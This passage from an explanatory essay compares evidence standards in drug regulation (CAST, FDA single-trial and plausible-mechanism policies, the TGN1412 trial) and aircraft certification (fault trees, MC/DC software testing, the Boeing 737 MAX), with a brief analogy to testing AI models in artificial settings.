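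The same problem arises with evidence of harm. CAST enrolled most of its patients soon after a heart attack, when few such patients had their blocked arteries reopened. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticizes later guidelines for warning against flecainide in nearly all structural heart disease, including kinds that CAST had not studied, and against a related drug that it had not tested. These broader warnings may have been wise, but they did not follow from CAST's results.

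An average result can hide opposite effects even among a trial's own patients. Many of the women in the 2002 hormone trial were over 60, and some researchers think estrogen protects the heart in women aged 50 to 59. Howick notes that many others doubt this, but the trial counts against giving hormones to the older women.

Trials can miss rare harms, as the rule of three implies, and late ones. Patients in CAST took the drugs for ten months on average, which was long enough to reveal deaths from arrhythmia but not a slow-growing cancer. There are also too many possible drug interactions to test them all. A thousand medicines make 499,500 possible pairs, and many elderly patients take five or more at once. Doctors can foresee some dangerous pairs, such as lithium and a diuretic, because they know how the body handles each drug.

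Mechanistic understanding, if it is good enough, can fill the gaps a trial leaves about drug interactions and about patients unlike those in the trial. Howick and Aronson warn that such knowledge is often incomplete, may come from laboratory conditions that do not resemble a patient's body, and sometimes involves mechanisms that behave paradoxically. Researchers may also need to know how a new population responds before they can know that a mechanism works the same way in it, a problem called the "extrapolator's circle."

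### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomized trials the standard for judging treatments, gives mechanisms little weight. A widely used Oxford ranking of evidence puts "mechanism-based reasoning" at the bottom. By contrast, Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that establishing that a treatment causes an outcome normally requires showing both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism connects them.

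Howick objects that medicine has often, and rightly, used treatments without knowing how they work. Patients took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative figures showing that antiseptic procedures reduced fatal fevers after childbirth. Other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain them, and many mothers may have died as a result.

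Williamson answers that the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not its details. Several large, careful trials can provide that evidence, because once they have ruled out bias and chance, something must connect the drug to the result. Howick thinks this is circular. If a positive trial automatically counts as evidence of a mechanism, he argues, the mechanism adds nothing to the case.

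Williamson and Howick also disagree about why to reject the result of a 2001 trial, in which a researcher randomly chose half of 3,393 past hospital patients and had someone pray for them years after they had left. The patients prayed for had had shorter stays and shorter fevers. Williamson rejects the result because established science rules out a mechanism that works backward in time. Howick rejects it because the study was weak: the median stays differed by only a day, the researcher may have picked these outcomes afterward, and deaths were no lower among the patients prayed for. Both reasons seem good, and a regulator could use either.

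CAST can be read as support for either position. Howick treats it as a case where a trial overturned a mechanism. Williamson replies that such cases support the thesis, since cardiologists had a mechanism but had never established that patients on the drugs lived longer. Doctors following either rule in 1987 would have waited for a trial. The thesis fits less easily with the response to the results. The FDA and the manufacturers restricted the drugs within weeks, with no explanation for the deaths, and nobody could reasonably have asked them to wait for one. Williamson can say the trial showed that some lethal mechanism existed, but Howick's charge that this adds nothing seems right here.

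The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes the usual lesson of CAST. According to Holman, the experts never agreed on the theory. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials for approval had to count deaths or could count extra beats, which cost less. The cardiologist who chaired the expert panel had industry support and cut off discussion of the doubts. The companies then promoted the result as settled. Leefmann (2021) accepts this account for the sake of argument in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*. If it is right, doctors were misled partly by marketing, and the theory deserves less of the blame. But the companies could market the theory so effectively because it was plausible and no trial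 had yet contradicted it.

Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning under two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and must know how those mechanisms behave under treatment. They must also allow for the complexity of the body and for chance. In one of his examples, a large goiter (a swollen thyroid) presses on a patient's windpipe, and doctors have strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goiters safely. They hardly need a trial to conclude that the treatment will help the patient breathe more easily. The antiarrhythmic drugs would not have met Howick's conditions, because nobody had shown that suppressing irregular heartbeats prevented deaths.

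Williamson describes a similar case with higher stakes. When newborns cannot get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature, a machine can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Early observations suggested that this treatment raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood exactly why. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died.

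### Mechanism as a substitute for trials

The FDA has recently given mechanism a larger role. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then leaders of the agency, announced that it would now normally ask for one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. That evidence can come from mechanistic science, animal models, related drugs or other sources. The law did not change, since Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

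Prasad and Makary present the statistical case for two trials, then argue against it. By the usual convention, an inert drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 0.025², or about 0.06%, chance of doing so in two. Prasad and Makary reply that companies no longer test inert substances at random, because they know much more about how their drugs work.

This reply depends on how many of the drugs that reach a final trial work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do, and that a trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. One trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs would be useless. Requiring two positive trials would reduce that share to less than 1%, but 19 working drugs would fail. If better biology raised the number of working drugs to 500, a single trial would pass 450 of them and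 about 12 useless ones, so less than 3% of the approved drugs would be useless. Good mechanistic evidence can thus provide much of the protection against useless drugs that a second trial would, but only if drugs with a convincing mechanism usually work.

Prasad and Makary also point out that additional trials don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Encainide and flecainide would have passed any number of trials that counted extra heartbeats. Under the new policy, the FDA may still ask for more studies when a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial used a surrogate outcome. But a surrogate can also correctly predict whether a drug helps patients. The agency approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply.

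For some patients, a randomized trial is impossible. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose mutations had left his liver unable to clear ammonia properly. They used a gene-editing therapy designed for those mutations, so nobody could have recruited a control group. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for such therapies, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a developer must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected to the disease, and the therapy must act directly on that cause. According to AGG's *New Frontier*, developers can support their case with evidence that the therapy reached its target, changes in biomarkers and a comparison with the usual course of the disease.

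People often call this the plausible mechanism pathway, but the FDA says it is not a new approval pathway, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. Developers must still provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. In practice, knowledge of the mechanism replaces the randomized comparison, and this knowledge is usually stronger than what cardiologists had in the 1980s. They knew that extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but not whether they caused it. In a disease caused by a single faulty gene, researchers know the cause and can often check whether the therapy has corrected the gene and whether the missing protein has appeared.

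They know less about what else the therapy does. An editing tool may cut DNA in the wrong place, and the harm may take years to show. One patient's good result is almost no evidence of how often that happens. The FDA can learn more by pooling results from closely related therapies. In October 2026 it issued a second draft guidance, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, and took comments until 27 November. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, this draft covers products whose developers test several variants under a single application for human trials. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for treating different subsets of patients with the same disease. Both drafts are non-binding.

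## Animal and laboratory tests: the TGN1412 trial of 2006

When people first take a new drug, no human trial has shown what dose is safe, so developers choose the dose from preclinical tests in cells or animals. An antibody called TGN1412 had passed such tests when researchers in London gave it to six healthy men in March 2006. All six needed intensive care within 16 hours.

### The drug and its animal tests

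TGN1412 acts on T cells, white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to activate. Its main receptor has to recognize a fragment of something foreign, and a second receptor, CD28, has to receive a confirming signal. In the 1990s researchers discovered a few antibodies, which they called superagonists, that bind to an unusual spot on CD28 and activate T cells without the first signal.

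The company TeGenero developed TGN1412 as a superagonist for human CD28. It hoped to treat a leukemia in which patients are short of T cells, according to St. Clair (2008), in *The calm after the cytokine storm*. It also hoped to treat autoimmune diseases. In rats, a similar antibody had multiplied regulatory T cells, which hold other immune cells back, and eased arthritis.

TGN1412 itself binds only weakly to rodent CD28, so TeGenero chose cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys, two species of macaque. According to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), it chose them because the outer part of CD28 has the same sequence in these monkeys as in people, and the drug binds to it about as strongly. Cynomolgus monkeys received four weekly doses of 5 or 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Their T cells multiplied, as intended. At the higher dose, three cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other,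 rose moderately. TNF-α and interferon-γ, two cytokines that drive severe inflammation, hardly changed, and the monkeys stayed well.

TeGenero therefore took 50 mg/kg as the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm. The starting dose for people was 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower.

### Six volunteers in one morning

The trial began at 8 a.m. on 13 March in a unit that the research company Parexel rented at Northwick Park Hospital. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff started a new infusion every 10 minutes, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer already had symptoms when staff infused the eighth.

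The hospital doctors who took over the men's care described the course of the illness in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). The table is based on their paper, and most of its times up to five and a half hours are medians.

| Time after infusion | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Severe headache in five men and shivering in four; TNF-α at more than 600 times its starting level |
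| 1 hour 17 minutes | Lower back pain in all six |
| 4 hours | Low blood pressure and a racing heart in all six |
| 4 hours 40 minutes | Fever of 39.5 to 40°C |
| 5 hours | First signs of respiratory failure, in one man |
| 5½ hours | First dose of a steroid |
| 8 hours | Lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, down by 97% |
| 12 hours | One man on a ventilator and in intensive care |
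| 16 hours | Transfer of the other five to intensive care |
| 16 to 20 hours | Failing lungs and kidneys and disordered clotting in all six |

Under the trial's protocol, an outside laboratory analyzed the blood samples, so the doctors did not have the results while the illness developed. Four of the men improved markedly after two days. The other two spent 11 and 21 days in intensive care, and one had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. All six survived. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination or manufacturing error.

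### Why the monkeys stayed well

TeGenero had relied on a mechanistic argument that macaques should respond to the drug as people do, because it acts through CD28 and macaques have the same CD28. The argument fails because the receptor is not on the same cells in both species.

After an infection, some T cells remain in the tissues as effector memory cells, ready to release cytokines quickly if the infection returns. In people, these cells carry CD28, but macaque CD4+ T cells (the group that includes helper T cells) lose it as they become effector memory cells. The drug binds to CD28, so it could not bind to these cells in the monkeys. Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, identify the volunteers' CD4+ effector memory cells as the source of the cytokines that made them ill.

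Researchers took years to work this out. They suspected early on that the receptor differed after all, and St. Clair still listed a difference of four amino acids in 2008. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work disproved this. In *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008) found that the parts of CD28 outside and inside the cell were the same in humans and macaques, but that superagonists set off a long-lasting calcium signal, a sign of activation, only in human T cells.

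Emens and colleagues write that the difference in memory cells was overlooked during the monkey tests, but *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* describes it as unknown in 2006. If nobody knew of the difference, even a careful reviewer could not have found the gap in TeGenero's argument from the documents alone. A laboratory comparison of human and monkey cells might have revealed it.

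Rodents were protected for a different reason. Laboratory rats and mice live in clean rooms and catch few infections, so they develop few effector memory cells. Their regulatory T cells also restrain the other T cells. In *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (2009), Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues removed the regulatory cells from mice before giving them a mouse superagonist, and inflammatory cytokines then spread through the animals' blood.

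A test on animals or cells is only as reliable as the claim that they respond as people do. TeGenero based that claim on the receptor that monkeys and people share, but the response also depended on which cells carried the receptor. This is another example of the extrapolator's circle, because the developers needed to know how people respond to know whether monkeys were a good model. Tests of AI models in artificial settings depend on a similar claim that a model behaves there as it would in real use.

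### Why human blood cells did not react either

Tests on human cells avoid the differences between species, but the usual test did not reveal the danger of TGN1412. In this test, a laboratory adds the drug to white cells from a blood sample and measures the cytokines they release. When TGN1412 was added, the cells neither released cytokines nor multiplied.

Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that Britain's national institute for biological standards ran blood tests after the trial, when the drug's effects were known, and again saw no cytokine storm. The investigators concluded that a rapid release of cytokines from "simple ligation of CD28", meaning the mere binding of the drug to its receptor, could not explain the volunteers' reaction.

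The laboratory tests missed the reaction because they used T cells from blood. In tissue, T cells constantly touch other cells and receive faint signals through their main receptor. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* explains that superagonists work only on cells with this background signal, which T cells circulating in the blood have lost. When researchers later restored the signal by growing blood cells packed closely together before adding the drug, the cells reacted.

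Stebbings and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, had already found other ways to reproduce the reaction. They tried six ways of presenting the drug to white blood cells. When they dried it onto the plastic wells of a test plate and added human cells, the cells released large amounts of TNF-α and other cytokines. The same happened when the drug was in solution and the blood cells shared the well with cells of the kind that line blood vessels. Macaque blood cells did not react. The new tests matched both the volunteers' illness and the monkeys' good health, which is better evidence that the tests work than a match with the volunteers alone. However, the team designed them for one drug, when its effect on people was already known.

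Researchers still disagree about how much the antibody's stem contributed. An antibody is shaped like a Y. Its two arms bind the target, and its stem, the Fc region, can attach to Fc receptors on other immune cells. A neighboring cell that holds many antibodies by the stem may pull the CD28 receptors together and strengthen the signal. *Living in LALA land* (Hale, 2024) argues that scientists have underestimated this effect. TeGenero's researchers had seen that the arms without the stem did not make T cells multiply. They used an IgG4 stem, which many believed to be nearly inert, although Hale and colleagues had found in 1996 that another antibody with an IgG4 stem could trigger cytokine release in patients.

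Some of the laboratory evidence fits Hale's view. Waibler and colleagues got a calcium signal from TGN1412 only when they linked the antibodies together with a second antibody, and a plastic surface may hold them together in a similar way. But a version of TGN1412 with a mutation intended to silence the stem was still active. Hale suggests that this mutation leaves one of the Fc receptors, FcγRIIb, able to bind, and concedes that it is still unclear which receptors matter. The two explanations are compatible, since the missing CD28 can account for the monkeys' good health even if human cells needed help from Fc receptors to react so violently. Whether Fc receptors contribute matters to developers because they can redesign an antibody's stem.

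### Warnings before the trial

Hale also published a figure from the brochure that TeGenero wrote for the trial's investigators. It shows human T cells releasing high levels of the cytokines interferon-γ, TNF-α and especially IL-2 after contact with TGN1412 fixed to a surface. Before anyone took the drug, the company therefore had a result much like that of Stebbings and colleagues. According to Hale, somebody had removed the figure from the version that the public and the official expert panel saw, and Britain's medicines regulator released it only after years of litigation. In 2008 St. Clair complained that TeGenero's preclinical evidence "conspicuously" lacked data on human T cells, but if Hale is right, the data existed and the people who had them gave more weight to the results from monkeys.

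Doctors also had experience with related drugs. OKT3, an older antibody that acts on T cells, caused such severe cytokine release that doctors usually gave it with high doses of steroids and with intensive care at hand. TeGenero mentioned the possibility of a cytokine reaction in its brochure but rated the risk as fairly low because of the monkey results.

A short calculation would have given another warning. If C is the concentration of a drug in the blood, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of its receptors, the share of receptors it occupies is roughly

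C / (C + K)

For TGN1412, the dissociation constant K is about 2 nanomoles per liter. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg puts 7 mg of antibody into a 70 kg man, who has about 3 liters of blood plasma, so the drug's concentration C is about 16 nanomoles per liter. The drug would occupy C/(C + K) = 16/18, or about 90%, of the CD28 receptors. At the monkeys' top dose, the share is above 99.9%. Cutting that dose by a factor of 500 reduced the number of occupied receptors by only about a tenth, so the first volunteers were getting close to the maximum effect of a drug that switches immune cells on.

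### Starting low and dosing one person at a time

The British health secretary appointed a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The panel's final report made 22 recommendations for first trials in humans, nine of them on study design (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

The panel wanted developers to be cautious and stop relying only on the dose that was harmless in animals. They could instead start from the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people. Emens and colleagues report that a MABEL based on tests of closely packed human cells would have made TGN1412's first dose 200 times lower. Aiming to occupy 10% of receptors in the calculation above would have made it about 70 times lower.

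This rule also depends on a stand-in. A developer who looked for the minimum effect in the standard blood-cell test would have found no effect at any dose, and might have concluded that 0.1 mg/kg was cautious. The receptor calculation avoids this weakness because it needs only the dose and the strength of binding. It is therefore safer to estimate the starting dose in several ways and take the lowest result.

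According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the panel also recommended that researchers in trials like this one dose one person first, then wait long enough for adverse reactions to appear. St. Clair thinks a longer interval would have spared the other five men. Two hours would probably have been enough, since all the severe headaches began within 90 minutes.

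Staggered dosing works even if nobody understands the drug, but only against harm that appears quickly. Attarwala describes a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, in which the first patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week. The researchers stopped giving everyone the drug, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher, and an earlier study of 43 patients had lasted only two to four weeks. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, which began to sicken in the 12th week. Woodchucks were a reasonable stand-in for the patients, but nobody had treated them for long enough before the trial.

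### The drug's return at lower doses

TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, but its antibody came back under the name TAB08. Hünig, one of the discoverers of superagonists, explains why in *The rise and fall of the CD 28 superagonist TGN 1412* (2016). At low doses, the drug acts mainly on regulatory T cells in people, as the rat experiments had suggested. At the dose the volunteers received in 2006, it also activates effector memory cells.

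A new trial gave healthy volunteers very low doses. *In or out of control*, a review of regulatory T cells, reports that IL-10, a cytokine that indicates regulatory T cell activity, rose in their blood. Trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis followed. The new trial makes it likely that a low enough dose would have prevented the disaster. In 2008 St. Clair had doubted that anyone would ever know whether a lower dose would have done so.

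### Replacing tests on primates

American policy is moving away from animal tests. In 2022 Congress recognized that other methods could support the start of human trials, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace animals in preclinical safety studies (Holland & Knight, 2025). The FDA (2026) then issued a rule on 21 September that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The FDA Modernization Act 3.0, a bill that would make the agency carry out the 2022 law in full, passed the House in July 2026 and went to the Senate, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026).

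Antibodies came first because most are active only in primates. The FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), a draft guidance, covers single-target antibodies other than cancer drugs, for which the agency issued a separate draft in May 2026. It generally drops studies of more than three months in monkeys, dogs and other non-rodents if the developer adds a risk assessment based on all the evidence, including the drug's mechanism. In some cases it drops animal toxicity studies entirely, for example when the antibody has no effect in any test species, or when animal results for similar antibodies have failed to predict harm in people. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, according to GaBI Online's *FDA Monoclonal Antibody Testing Guidance faces industry scrutiny* (2026).

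The non-binding draft recommends that developers who use animals choose a species in which the antibody binds to its target and has the intended effect. Macaques would have met both conditions for TGN1412, since the drug bound to their CD28 and their T cells multiplied. A developer of a new CD28 superagonist could skip monkey tests today, but only because TGN1412's effects in six people showed that such tests do not predict the human reaction.

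Another FDA draft, on validating non-animal methods, suggests using laboratory tests to study toxic effects that animals cannot reproduce because of differences between species (quoted in RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*). But human cells in a dish are still a stand-in for a human body, and TGN1412 passed the standard test on human blood cells as well as the monkey test. Developers can at least try a new method on drugs whose effects in people are known. For example, a test for antibodies that activate T cells should react strongly to TGN1412, and the standard blood-cell test would fail that check.

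## Engineering analysis and process audits in aircraft certification

Aircraft engineers can calculate far more about their product than drug developers can, and regulators accept calculations for failures too rare to observe in any test.

To earn a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design, a manufacturer must show that the design complies with every applicable airworthiness rule. Some rules call for physical tests of a limit. In the United States, for example, the structure must bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without breaking. In 2006 Airbus bent an A380 wing in a test rig, and it broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load. Because the engineers' calculations had been almost right, Airbus was allowed to strengthen the wing and show by further calculation, rather than a second test, that it was strong enough.

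Hydraulics, electronics and flight controls can fail in too many combinations to test them all. The main American rule for such systems is federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1309, and Europe has a closely matching one.

### The permitted probability of each failure

Under section 25.1309, the more severe a failure's effects, the less probable it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule, gives these approximate limits:

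| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

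Designers must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, is catastrophic. They have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They assumed that a design had no more than 100 possible failures of this kind, which gave each one a limit of one in a billion. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 90,000 hours, a failure exactly at that limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening in the fleet.

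### A fault tree with two channels

As Butler and Finelli calculated, no practical test can demonstrate such a low rate for a complete system. Engineers derive it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. They first list the aircraft's functions and assess how severe the effects would be if each were lost or went wrong. For each serious outcome, they then draw a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

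Suppose that two identical channels control an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower its nose. Either channel can do the job alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer can support that figure with about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. Both channels must fail before the pilots lose control, so the tree joins them with an AND gate, and the probabilities multiply:

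P(both fail in the same hour) = 10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10

This is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The multiplication assumes that the channels fail independently. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a leak that soaks two computers in the same bay. An OR gate adds this common cause to the tree:

P(loss of control) ≈ 10^−7 + 10^−10 ≈ 10^−7

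The result is a thousand times worse than before and a hundred times the limit. A third channel in the same bay would hardly help. To meet the limit with two channels, the manufacturer would have to show that fewer than about one in 11,000 channel failures has a shared cause.

For this reason, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers check which components are close together in each zone of the aircraft, and what a burst tire, a bird or a lightning strike could damage all at once. They also look for mistakes in design or maintenance that would affect every channel. A fault tree gives the probability only of failures that the engineers who built it thought of, and before the Boeing 777 accident at Heathrow, nobody had recognized the ice that cut off fuel to both engines as a common cause.

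Hidden failures also invalidate the multiplication. If one elevator channel can fail without a warning, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1% chance that it has failed by the end of that period. The probability of losing control in the next hour is then 10^−7 again. To get back to one in a billion, mechanics would have to check the channel every ten hours. Until recently, American rules did not prevent the certification of an aircraft that could be destroyed by a hidden failure and one other failure, as the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges. That document amended section 25.1309 to limit the risk.

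The FAA does not accept a low calculated probability of failure as sufficient by itself. Data on component failures are imprecise, and a calculation cannot override experience showing that a failure does happen.

### Software levels instead of failure rates

A fault tree needs a failure rate for each part, but engineers have no established way to supply one for complex software. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in the program, not because it wears out, so an identical copy in the second channel will fail on the same input. Two pumps, by contrast, rarely wear out at the same time. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, write that the usual statistical approaches to quality do not apply to software. This claim is too sweeping for moderate failure rates, but it is correct for rates as low as one in a billion.

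The FAA therefore accepts evidence of how carefully developers made and checked the program. The standard for this is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have, and each level has a list of objectives. The coverage requirements below are the same as in the previous edition, DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues describe.

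| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision, plus all that level B requires |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each outcome of every decision, plus every statement |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Auditors check, for example, that reviewers compared the code with the design, and that developers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. The tests must be based on the requirements, and a tool measures which parts of the code they run. Code that the tests never run may be left over from an earlier version or do something nobody asked for, or the developers may have forgotten a requirement. Developers are not supposed to fill the gap with a test based on the code, because its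 expected results could repeat the code's mistakes.

The criterion for level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Imagine a program that lets an aircraft's thrust reversers deploy only if "A and (B or C)" is true. A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, B that the left wheels are carrying weight, and C that the right wheels are. Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations. MC/DC requires only that the tests show each condition changing the outcome while the others stay fixed, and four tests can do this:

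| Test | A | B | C | Reversers may deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, only B between tests 1 and 3, and only C between tests 3 and 4. The outcome changes in each pair.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, compared with 2^n to test every combination. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination would require about 69 billion and take 22 years at 100 tests per second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of some 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne units. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more.

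Level B requires only that each decision evaluate to both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. A program that checked only the lever would pass both and could deploy the reversers in flight. Test 3 exposes this mistake, but MC/DC misses others. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", the program would pass all four tests with full coverage but fail to deploy the reversers on a normal landing with all wheels down. A tester working from the requirements would surely try a normal landing and find the error.

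### Evidence that the process works

There is little published evidence on how much these audits improve reliability. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, studied about 6,000 lines of code that kept a scientific satellite pointing the right way. They first tested whether the software did what it was supposed to do, and found errors such as a threshold of 1.7453 instead of 0.0017453. They then measured coverage and added tests until they reached MC/DC.

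The first round of tests had missed much of the code for handling errors. For instance, neither of the satellite's two magnetometers had failed in testing, so the software had never had to switch between them. The added tests revealed important errors that the first round could not have detected, and some that a weaker coverage criterion would have missed. MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson call this one data point and not a definitive result. Critics in the industry said that MC/DC cost a lot and found few errors, but companies published no data to support this.

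Finding more errors does not show how often the remaining ones will cause failures. The safety record of airliners is broader evidence, and the FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. But that record also depends on redundancy, maintenance and pilots, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from the software audits, or whether level A programs fail less often than level B ones.

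### The Boeing 737 MAX

Auditors check a program against its requirements, but in the Boeing 737 MAX those requirements were flawed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines added lift that made the control column feel too light. Boeing found this during development and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

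Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in extreme maneuvers at high speed, and to move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, and removed a condition based on a second type of sensor. MCAS then relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which are small vanes on the sides of the nose.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". If it had rated this as catastrophic, section 25.1309 would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would notice the tail moving and counter it within about four seconds. Analysts have no pilot error rate to put into a fault tree, because the FAA considers such figures infeasible. If the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, they may treat the pilots' action as successful,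 in effect giving it a failure probability of zero.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone. Boeing had not simulated that movement together with the shaking control column and the speed and altitude alerts that a false sensor reading would also cause.

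On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew pulled it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. They also criticized the repair of the sensor, the airline's maintenance records and the crew's teamwork. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. This showed that pilots could do what Boeing expected, but that crew had the help of a third pilot, and Boeing's analysis depended on nearly every crew succeeding.

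Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for cutting that power. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless the design was corrected. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to the chairman of the House committee, who made the estimate public a year later. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 100,000 hours, 15 crashes amount to 3 per 100 million flight hours, which is 30 times the limit for one catastrophic failure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

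An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. A sensor had again given a false reading. The pilots cut power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and attributed the false reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, and that the investigators should have written more about how the crew handled the aircraft.

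The pilots of the first aircraft to crash had never heard of MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements by concealing the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group removed MCAS from its pilot training report. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. Boeing also discovered in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but told the FAA only after the first crash.

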